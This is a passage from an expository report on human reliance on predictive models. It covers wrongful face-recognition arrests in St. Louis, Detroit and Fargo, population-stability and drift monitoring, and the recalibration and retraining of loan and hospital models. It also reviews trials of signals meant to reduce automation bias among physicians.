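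The two kinds of study also define an error differently. Experimenters know the right answer to each case. In Allegheny, an "error" is a gap between the displayed score and the score the model would have produced from correct data, and the corrected score can still be wrong about a child. In the courts, nobody knows which recommendations were errors, and a judge may reject an accurate forecast on principle.

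The most plausible explanation for the Allegheny result is that workers could look up the correct information. They did best at catching false zeros, which family records would contradict, while people reading a vignette have few ways to check a plausible mistake. Researchers could test this by giving hotline staff the same invented calls and the same wrong scores, and letting only half of them use the records system. If the advantage disappeared without the records, the county's success would give little reason to expect staff at a bank or hospital to catch errors from a model that is no longer accurate when the records themselves are correct.

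## Investigations of individual failures: face recognition and arrests

Call workers in Allegheny could check a faulty score against a family's records. Detectives who get a name from face-recognition software can often check it against more evidence, such as alibis, bank statements and phone data. In the wrongful arrests that journalists and courts have examined, detectives mostly failed to make these checks.

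### How a face search works

A search starts with a *probe image* of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with a *gallery* of photographs of known people, such as mug shots, and returns a ranked list of the closest faces. A human reviewer compares these candidates with the probe and picks one or none. The chosen candidate may be an innocent person who looks like the culprit, so detectives should find separate evidence linking that person to the crime before they seek a warrant.

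In face recognition, distribution shift can come from the probe image, the picture police search with. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that nobody has independently tested it on the poor images police often use. For example, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a search led them to him. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit, the probe image was grainy and badly lit, and the thief was not looking at the camera. The complaint also quotes a former Detroit police chief's estimate that the technology alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. Although this figure was not measured, it suggests that the department knew how weak a match could be. Such a system is unreliable on poor images from the time it is deployed,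 so these errors do not show that it has become less accurate over time.

The culprit may also be missing from the gallery, in which case every candidate is innocent. A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit but also contains more look-alikes. If one person in 100,000 resembles the probe closely enough to make the list, a gallery of 250,000 will contain two or three such people, and a gallery of ten million will contain about 100.

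Over-reliance begins when an officer treats a candidate from face recognition software as an identification. The Post found a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Showing the candidate's photo to a witness can make the problem worse. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who guesses will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But if software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, he may look more like the culprit than the other five do, and the witness is likely to pick him even if he is innocent. The ACLU of Georgia counts at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind.

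### A masked face in St. Louis

The Post reconstructed one such case from court records and body-camera footage. In December 2020 two men beat Michael Feldman, a security guard, on a train platform outside St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Months later Matthew Shute, a transit detective, used a face recognition system to compare a still of an attacker in a hood and a surgical mask with more than 250,000 mug shots. The system's manual required a high-quality image, but Shute ran the search anyway. One of the candidates was Christopher Gatlin, whose mug shot was on file because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

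City policy barred officers from basing a decision on a match alone, so the detectives needed other evidence. In August 2021 they showed Feldman six photographs. They had brought in a third officer to run the lineup impartially, as the protocol required, but Matthew Welle, a city detective, intervened. Feldman first discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man. Welle urged him to think about the attacker's complexion and picture the men in a stocking cap, and Feldman switched to Gatlin.

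Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint six days later. They wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified", without mentioning that software had produced his name. St. Louis County police say a supervisor must review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest. They declined to discuss this case, so it is unclear whether a supervisor reviewed it.

The prosecutor could have watched the recording of the lineup, which a police report mentioned, but did not learn of it until months after the arrest. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately ruled the identification inadmissible. Shute testified that he did not consider the method reliable, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. He thinks he was at home on the day of the attack but cannot prove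 it, because police first approached him eight months later.

### The wrong photograph in Fargo

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, says she had never been to North Dakota when police arrested her in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo. In April and May, a woman had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars there. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photo on a fake ID through their face recognition software, which suggested Lipps.

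The table follows the police account in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) and Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). PPC Land describes the detective's comparison, and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) summarises Lipps's complaint.

| Step | Available check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
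| West Fargo sends Lipps's name to Fargo | Ask which photo West Fargo had searched | Detectives wrongly assumed that the search had included surveillance stills |
| Fargo considers her as a suspect | Run the stills through the state system | Nobody did so until March 2026 |
| A detective compares her photos with the footage | Look for differences | The detective wrote that her face, build and hair matched; her complaint says that her build, features and tattoos differed |
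| Fargo prepares the case | Ask Lipps where she had been | Nobody contacted her before the arrest |
| Fargo seeks a warrant | Review by a prosecutor and a judge | The prosecutor's office reviewed the case and a judge issued the warrant |
| Lipps is in jail | Interview her and check her alibi | Police interviewed her on 19 December, a week after her lawyer gave them evidence of an alibi |

The court dismissed the charges on 23 December, 11 days after police received the alibi evidence. Lipps had been in custody for more than five months by then, although some of her time in a Tennessee jail was for an unrelated probation matter. Fargo police say they did not know until 5 December that she was in the local jail, where she had been since 30 October.

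Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, first defended the department by pointing to its "checks and balances". A week later, in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), he acknowledged that detectives had overlooked steps. According to KFGO, the mayor argued that the warrant showed a court had found probable cause. But the prosecutor and the judge had to rely on the evidence police gave them, so their approval added little protection if neither had new information about Lipps.

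Even a perfect search could not have identified the thief from that photo because, as Zibolski pointed out, a person who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. The software also correctly identified Jason Vernau, whom Miami police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented his arrest, because an investigator at the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque there on the same day.

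Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### How a suggested match changes a reviewer's judgment

The detective in Fargo compared Lipps with the thief after software had suggested her. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how such a suggestion affects the comparison. They gave 376 paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for one group and to a human for another. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one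 label and half saw the other, so half of the labels were wrong. The results exclude 33 volunteers who failed an easy test with celebrity faces.

| Label | Pairs of different people judged the same | Pairs of the same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Howard and colleagues found that volunteers were about equally good at telling faces apart with and without labels, but accepted a weaker resemblance as a match when the label was "same person". This suggests that the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required, rather than distracting them from the faces. A detective could therefore study two photographs carefully and still be biased by the software's suggestion.

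It made almost no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human. Changing the label from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 in the human group. The trial of doctors in Pakistan lacked this comparison. For faces, at least, the result supports the objection that people are influenced by suggestions whether or not they come from a machine.

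The bias is also smaller than one might infer from the wrongful arrests. Volunteers declared a false match 25% of the time when shown a wrong "same person" label and 19% of the time when shown no label, so most of the errors made with the label would probably have happened without it. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and a search makes the task harder by selecting faces that look alike. An officer's visual comparison is therefore a weak check even if the officer does not tend to defer to software.

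The volunteers were not police officers, their mistakes could not send anyone to jail, and they judged single pairs of faces instead of choosing from a long list. Some conditions of real police work could increase the bias. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that labels had more influence when faces were masked, as Feldman's attacker was. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect when people are rushed. Training may help, but a trained examiner for the state of Michigan still wrongly picked Williams out of hundreds of candidates, and later testified that she "loved" how his facial hair and lips matched the thief's.

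### "Only a lead"

Police usually reply that a match is only a lead. Zibolski told reporters that West Fargo's result was "not an identification, it's a potential suspect", according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. A similar defence appears in the industry's trade press, where Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames the way police use the software.

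Some police treat a face recognition match as a lead that needs other evidence. Police in West Fargo had the same lead on Lipps but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence. Federal investigators who used face recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 also gathered phone locations and social media posts.

The Post's records show that many departments did not follow this rule. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records of 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated their matches. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. That is about two-thirds of the 23 departments, but the share of their arrests that lacked such evidence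 could be different. The 23 may also be unusual, since few departments keep such records.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as corroboration. Several departments told The Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photos show the same person. The prosecutor in Florence, Kentucky, where police had made four arrests without independent corroboration, said he trusted officers to use common sense. But Howard's volunteers often made false matches on difficult pairs, and a "same person" label made these errors more common. An officer who compares the photos, or shows the candidate to a witness, can believe the lead has been confirmed when the only evidence is still a resemblance. The defence that a match is merely a lead is therefore sound only if police look for a different kind of evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint.

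In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest lawsuit against a Florence detective over a face recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio had spent time in jail over a cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge wrote that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective did so.

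Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant. Woodbridge, New Jersey, settled with Nijeer Parks for the same amount without admitting wrongdoing. Woodbridge police had arrested Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

### What the known cases leave out

The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. By June 2026 the count was over a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). In one of the newer cases, police wrongly accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. The higher count doesn't show that the error rate is rising, because police may be running more searches and journalists may be looking harder for cases.

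Calculating an error rate from these counts requires knowing how many arrests followed a match. If there had been 2,000 such arrests by January 2025, eight errors would be one in 250, and if there had been 20,000, one in 2,500. Either rate would be ten times too low if only one in ten wrongful arrests had come to light. Police rarely disclose that they used the software, and The Post found only seven states with laws that explicitly require disclosure. An innocent person who accepted a plea deal would also probably never appear in the count. One of the four people arrested in Florence pleaded guilty, though that person may well have been guilty.

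Investigations of wrongful arrests also leave out successful checks. If a detective confirms a candidate's alibi and moves on, there is no arrest to investigate. In every wrongful arrest The Post knew of, police had failed to connect the person to the crime independently, but this is partly because proper checks make a wrongful arrest less likely. Individual cases also can't show whether police would have wrongly arrested someone else without the software.

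Seven of the eight people in The Post's count are Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some algorithms misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. The gallery and the officers could also contribute to the disparity, because a gallery of mug shots contains only people whom police have already arrested, and officers decide which candidates to pursue. Eight cases are too few to separate these effects from those of the software.

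Better records would help with some of these gaps. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued after the Lipps case, calls for a monthly review of all searches and how the cases ended. If many departments published figures from such reviews, researchers could at least calculate how often a search leads to an arrest and how often the charges fail. The figures would still leave out innocent people who were never cleared.

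## Tests of monitoring, recalibration and retraining

Fargo's monthly review of face searches looks at how cases ended. Banks and hospitals often can't wait for outcomes, so they also monitor the data a model receives and the scores it produces. If either changes, they have to decide whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it or stop using it. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on past records, where nobody acted on the alarms or the updated predictions.

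### The population stability index

Lenders commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI) to measure how much their applicants have changed. The bank sorts applicants into bins, such as bands of credit score, and compares each bin's current share of applicants with its old share:

PSI = sum over bins of (current share − old share) × ln(current share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shares in three bins change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%.

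| Bin | Old share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

The index is 0.063. No bin's contribution can be negative, so changes in different bins can't cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a major change.

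But the index doesn't measure outcomes, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In the invented loan example, the index is highest, at 0.13, for the covariate shift, where both of the model's probabilities are still correct. It is only 0.02 for the label shift, where defaults double, and zero for the concept shift, because the applications look the same as before.

Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, constructed two similar counterexamples from 3,300 invented borrowers. In the first, about 5,000 more borrowers join a group in which only 0.2% default. The index is 0.75, but the refitted scorecard is almost the same as the original. In the second, the index is below 0.005, but the default rate rises from 5% to 33% in one small group and falls from 20% to 6% in another. One characteristic multiplies a borrower's odds of default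 by about 9.5 in the original scorecard but by only 1.3 in the refitted one. Forrest and Djurovic deliberately chose data that suited the model badly, so these examples show what can happen but not how often.

One proposal is to weight each group's change by how far it would move the scorecard's coefficients, which should produce fewer unnecessary alarms. But the early-warning version still uses only the mix of applicants, so it would also miss a concept shift that doesn't change that mix.

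### Monitoring calibration as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are known, an institution can check the model's probabilities against them, but it has to decide how many recent cases to include. Suppose a hospital model predicts a 10% risk of death for a group of patients whose true risk has risen to 14%. Among 100 such patients, 14 deaths instead of the predicted 10 could easily be due to chance, while 140 deaths instead of 100 among 1,000 patients would very probably not be. But if the hospital admits 100 of these patients a month, its latest 1,000 cases cover ten months, and they will include patients from before the change until ten months after it.

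In 2020, Davis and colleagues proposed a way around this that uses a window of varying length. Guan and colleagues describe the system as updating the model's calibration curve as true outcomes arrive and tracking the calibration error within the window. The window can grow while the error is steady, which makes the estimate more precise. When the error rises past a set limit, the system raises an alarm and identifies the recent stretch of stable data. In the example, the window might grow to ten months and then shrink to the two or three months since the change. The hospital would then have a warning and a suitable set of patients for recalibrating the model.

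A fixed window is simpler. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which covers patients in hospital with Covid-19, uses the latest 2,000 patients, a number chosen after estimating how many the models needed. With either kind of window, the training data still lags by the length of the label delay.

### A shift detector in seven Toronto hospitals

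*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hospitals could detect harmful shifts without waiting for outcomes, and then repair the model. The study used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network predicted whether each patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 features included laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

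Subasri and colleagues' detector compares the model's predictions for two groups of patients, such as last year's and this fortnight's. It uses a statistical test, *maximum mean discrepancy*, to estimate whether both sets of predictions could plausibly come from the same distribution. The researchers chose this combination after trying several others on data they had artificially altered.

The detector found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test, which detects heart damage. But it found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, and the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A routine change in doctors' test orders can therefore harm a model more than new laboratory equipment does.

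The researchers found no shift when they treated the months of the Covid-19 pandemic as a single block. With a rolling 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A hospital that checked its model only once a year might have missed the shift.

However, frequent checks produce more false alarms. A daily test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 18 false alarms a year on average if nothing had changed. Subasri and colleagues got their best results with a 1% level, which would reduce the average to about four.

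The researchers tested two repairs. The first, *transfer learning*, starts with a model trained at several hospitals and adjusts it with data from the hospital that will use it. Training on all seven hospitals raised the average AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospitals, but that difference is well within the reported variation. As the researchers added more community patients to the training data, the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals.

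The second repair, *continual learning*, keeps updating the model after launch. Updates triggered by the detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best version trained on about 60 days of data, and longer training made the model forget useful patterns from earlier patients.

The paper reports that triggered updates raised the AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. This figure is almost certainly an error. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, whereas the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much. The researchers also seem to have tuned the updating rules on the same 18 months of data they used to evaluate them, which would make the updates look more effective than they were.

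### Changed X-rays and stable accuracy

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested similar detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. The classifier identified 14 conditions. Its average AUC barely changed when Covid-19 arrived, but a detector that combined features of the images with the classifier's outputs flagged the shift in the data. It also detected the end of the first wave, after a delay.

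The classifier was doing its listed tasks as well as before, so this can look like a false alarm, but accuracy on a fixed list of conditions can't show that patients now have a disease missing from the list. Averages can also hide failures on individual conditions. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for some individual conditions changed more.

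Detection depended heavily on who the new patients were. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to set off the combined detector, but for patients aged 65 and over it took a 30% increase. Sample size also mattered. The detector detected a 40% increase in male patients when each sample had 4,000 images, but never when it had 500. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, which would make the warning late.

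A hospital can also miss a change in a characteristic it doesn't record. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a screening tool for diabetic eye disease that developers test on varied patients and cameras. If hospitals use it mainly on poorer images, its accuracy could fall without any change in the patient details they track.

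The reverse problem is an alarm about a change that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) produced such alarms on purpose in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. Their chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into 1,024 numbers, which a final layer converts into predictions. Some combinations of these numbers don't affect the final layer's output. The researchers changed only those combinations, so every prediction stayed the same to at least 13 decimal places. A monitor that tracked the numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

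The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The first monitor raised an alarm for 97% of these changes and the second for 52%. Shifts in the average predicted probability were the best guide to how much the probabilities had worsened, but the internal numbers were better for judging how much the ranking had worsened. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of failure it most wants to catch. Neither classifier had reached the quality standard the researchers set in advance, which is a reason not to copy their exact thresholds.

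These experiments support checking a sample of recent cases by hand when a shift alarm goes off, but not retraining the model automatically.

### How often to update a loan model

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared ways of maintaining a model, using 1.35 million US consumer loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2007 and 2018. They trained a boosted-tree model with ten features on loans from before 2010 and tested it on loans from each year from 2010 to 2018.

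Yearly recalibration kept this model but corrected its probabilities with the previous year's outcomes. Yearly retraining fitted a new model to the latest three years of loans. The triggered policy acted only when the features had changed enough, and it retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years. The researchers assumed that recalibration costs one unit and retraining five, so these three updates should cost 7 units, but the paper reports 12. The extra 5 may be for training the policy's first model, though the paper doesn't say so.

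| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Average year-to-year change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, in percentage points. The fourth column is the sum of the year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error, so a lower figure means steadier performance.

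The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining for about a quarter of the reported cost. It would still be much cheaper if retraining cost no more than recalibration, because it made three updates instead of nine. More seriously, the reported cost covers only the work of updating. It leaves out the money a lender loses on bad loans because its model ranks borrowers less well, and for a large lender those losses could easily exceed the cost of a few more rounds of retraining.

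Recalibration barely affected the AUC, as expected. It lowered the average calibration error but made the model's calibration less consistent from year to year. Each year's correction was based on the previous year's loans, and the method was flexible enough to fit chance variation in them. A loan officer who has learned what a predicted risk of 20% usually means has to relearn it if the meaning changes every year.

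Rahman and Tabassum conclude that the triggered policy was also steadier than yearly retraining, but their evidence for this is weak. The two figures are 0.029 and 0.031, and their 95% intervals, 0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066, overlap almost completely. The interval for the model that was never updated starts at 0.033 and so excludes its own estimate of 0.032, probably because the researchers resampled the years in random order, which creates jumps that were not in the original data. They give no intervals for the AUC.

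The preprint has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the triggers by trying 69 settings on the same nine years they used to score them, and they report the chosen values inconsistently. They assumed that every year's outcomes were available at the end of that year, which is impossible for loans that run for several years. Lending Club was new in 2007 and probably made far fewer loans before 2010 than afterwards, so some of the benefit of retraining may come from having more data, not newer data. The ranking of the policies by steadiness is not believable, although the large gap in AUC between never updating and retraining yearly is believable.

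### Recalibration in medicine

Medical studies give more support to frequent recalibration. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than other ways of updating a model that predicts patients' deaths. The results of recalibration also depended least on the update schedule and the amount of past data.

This result only partly disagrees with the loan study, where yearly recalibration also improved average calibration and worsened only its steadiness. The recalibration method also matters. The loan study used *isotonic regression*, which can adjust predictions by different amounts at different levels of risk. A simpler method multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the label-shift example. It needs fewer outcomes and picks up less noise, but it can't fix a model that predicts too high a risk for some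 patients and too low a risk for others.

Updating a model that has not gone out of date can make it slightly worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that when the frequency of the outcome stayed constant in simulations, the updated models ended up less well calibrated than the model left alone. When the outcome became steadily more or less common, the unchanged model's calibration worsened, while the updated models generally stayed close to perfect calibration. An institution therefore gains from waiting for evidence of a change before updating, provided it gets that evidence soon enough.

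### Champions and challengers

A lender can use a *champion-challenger* test to decide when to replace its model, rather than choosing one update policy in advance. The model in use is the champion, and a new model replaces it only if it performs better on recent cases. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) simulated this on past loans in *PDx*. In each round, they trained four types of model, both on all the data so far and on only the most recent data. The model with the best AUC on the latest loans with known outcomes became the new champion.

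The table gives the AUC after 12 rounds.

| Loans | Unchanged model | Updated champion |
|---|---|---|
| US personal loans, month 12 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small-business loans, quarter 12 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheeler loans, month 12 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

The paper's summary table prints 0.725 for the last champion, but this doesn't match the monthly results or the stated gain of about 0.03.

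Updating the models helped in all three cases but didn't always stop their performance from declining. Even the updated two-wheeler model was worse after a year than the original had been at the start, when its AUC was 0.657. The best type of model for two-wheeler loans also changed, from a random forest in the first round to boosted trees in later ones. Neither way of choosing the training data was always better, which fits the back-tests, where old records improved predictions for cancer but worsened them for mortgages.

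This study handled delays more realistically than Rahman and Tabassum did, because it left a gap between the training loans and the loans it scored. But it did not test live lending decisions, where each new champion model would also affect which loans were available for the next round.

### Learning from pandemic loans

Loan data from the Covid-19 pandemic can distort a retrained model, because relief programmes let many struggling borrowers avoid default. In *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, Breeden (2025) notes that most lenders either dropped data from 2020 and 2021 or used them without adjustment, and proposes a correction.

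Breeden's method splits the log-odds of a borrower falling 60 days behind into the effects of the loan's age, the calendar month and the period in which the lender made the loan. Breeden estimated these effects from US mortgages going back to 1999, then fitted a credit score while holding the effects of loan age and calendar month fixed. If relief halved every borrower's odds of default in June 2020, the effect for that month would account for the change, and the score would only have to distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones in the same month.

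On loans from 2020 and 2021, the adjusted models had a *Gini coefficient* about 0.28 higher than the unadjusted ones. The Gini coefficient is 2 × AUC − 1, so this is a very large gain of about 0.14 in AUC. In calmer periods, the gain in Gini was between 0 and 0.05.

Breeden attributes the improvement to the adjustment removing the pandemic's influence from what the model learns in training. But the gain also appeared in models trained only on data from 2016 and 2017, before the pandemic. Part of the gain may come from the tests, which used the actual effect of each month and so gave adjusted models advance information about which months were bad. If the tests combined records from different months, this information would raise the Gini coefficient without the model ranking borrowers any better within a month.

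A lender using the method today would have to forecast those monthly effects. The correction also assumes that relief changed everybody's odds by the same factor, although some borrowers postponed payments and others did not. Breeden works for a company in this field, Deep Future Analytics, so an independent test would be valuable. Separating the effect of the month from that of the borrower is still sensible, and probably better than treating 2020 as an ordinary year.

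### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

The right response depends on what has failed and how much harm the model could do before a repair is ready.

| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| A faulty data feed or a redefined field | Correct the data |
| Good ranking, but probabilities too high or too low | Recalibrate |
| Worse ranking, with enough recent outcomes | Retrain |
| A risk of serious harm before a repair is ready | Suspend the model and use a fallback |

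In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report that an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator advises considering the speed, size, cause and likely impact of a change. A sudden, large change in a tool that diagnoses or triages patients may justify suspending the tool at once. A slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next planned update.

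Sometimes only the model's alert threshold needs to be changed. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening system that began to recall three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI had not changed. The remedy was to reset the threshold for the new software. A change in the mix of patients can also put many more of them over a treatment threshold, even when the model still ranks them just as accurately. A hospital should therefore track the number of alerts as well as accuracy, because its staff have to deal with every alert.

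Withdrawing a model is safe only if the institution has something else to use. Breeden reports that during the pandemic many lenders replaced their sophisticated scores with simple decision trees and cut-offs on credit-bureau scores. These rules were cruder, but staff could understand and change them quickly. A hospital that has relied on an alert for years may find it harder to do without, since newer staff may never have worked without it.

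### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Every repair except correcting the data or withdrawing the model needs recent outcomes. Suppose a bank makes two-year loans, and the link between applicants' features and default changes on 1 January 2027. If the bank wants to retrain on a full year of loans made after the change, the last of them ends in December 2029, so the repair takes three years even if the bank notices the change on the first day.

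Lenders shorten the wait by predicting an earlier outcome. Amed and colleagues defined a bad personal loan as one that fell 90 days behind within a year, and a bad two-wheeler loan as one that fell 30 days behind within three months. A model trained on these early outcomes may miss borrowers who default later, such as those who pay for a year and then lose their jobs. The wait is even longer for some medical scores. QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, is now updated yearly, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, but nobody will know the full outcome for this year's patients until the late 2030s.

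A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Amed and colleagues had data only on approved loans and list this among their study's limitations. The missing outcomes affect monitoring as well as retraining. Suppose the bank in the invented example rejects all 150 applicants with a missed payment and lends to the other 850. Everyone it lends to has the same score, so the AUC among its borrowers is 0.5, although it was 0.75 among all applicants. If the true default rate of the rejected group then falls from 40% to 8%, the bank's records will not show it. The bank could go on turning away good customers for years, and each retraining would use data that leaves them out.

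*Reject inference* is an attempt to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, usually from accepted applicants who resemble them. It fails when no accepted applicants resemble the rejected ones, as in the example, or when a loan officer rejected people for reasons the records don't contain. Records from other lenders can help if those lenders accepted the same people, but their loan terms may have differed.

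The most reliable solution is to lend to a small random share of the applicants whom the model would reject. With loans to 20 of the 150, the bank would expect eight defaults if their risk was still 40%, and one or two if it had fallen to 8%. Twenty loans would usually be enough to distinguish between these two cases, but the bank would have to wait two years for the result and pay for the defaults. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to test its risk tool, so this information will remain unavailable for some decisions.

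## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Until outcomes are known, an institution depends on a model's users to reject its errors. A good remedy for over-reliance lowers w, the share of wrong advice that people accept, without much reducing c, the share of right advice they accept. A remedy that only makes people trust the model less reduces both.

For yes-or-no decisions, the team-accuracy formula shows how far a remedy must lower w to make up for lowering c. If a model is right 90% of the time, right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so a remedy that lowers c by one point must lower w by nine points to keep team accuracy the same. At 75% model accuracy it must lower w by three points, and at 50% by only one. A remedy that doesn't improve team accuracy at launch may therefore improve it after distribution shift has made the model worse.

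People can make more correct decisions without getting better at spotting a model's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which some participants saw only a model's overall advice, while others also saw explanations, separate advice from each type of input, or both. The share of decisions in which participants accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice was 61.8% with overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions. But people with fuller displays were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed the model more often, and it was right in 75% of trials. With a model that was wrong more than half the time, the same change in behaviour would probably have made their decisions worse. The change therefore falls short of appropriate reliance, which a definition quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as the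 ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

### Signals about accuracy

Qazi's team tested two signals together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a traffic light for each case.

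According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

Physicians who saw the signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference to the three cases with correct advice, they raised scores on the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. The average is also compatible with a larger gain on the flawed cases, partly offset by a loss on the others because the signals made physicians doubt some good recommendations. In the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*,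 errors in half of the cases lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the signals may recover around half of such a loss.

The light's task was probably easier than it would be in a clinic, because a researcher planted the errors and other language models have a good chance of detecting those. Models trained on much the same text as ChatGPT may share the mistakes it makes on its own, and one of the three raters belongs to the same model family as ChatGPT.

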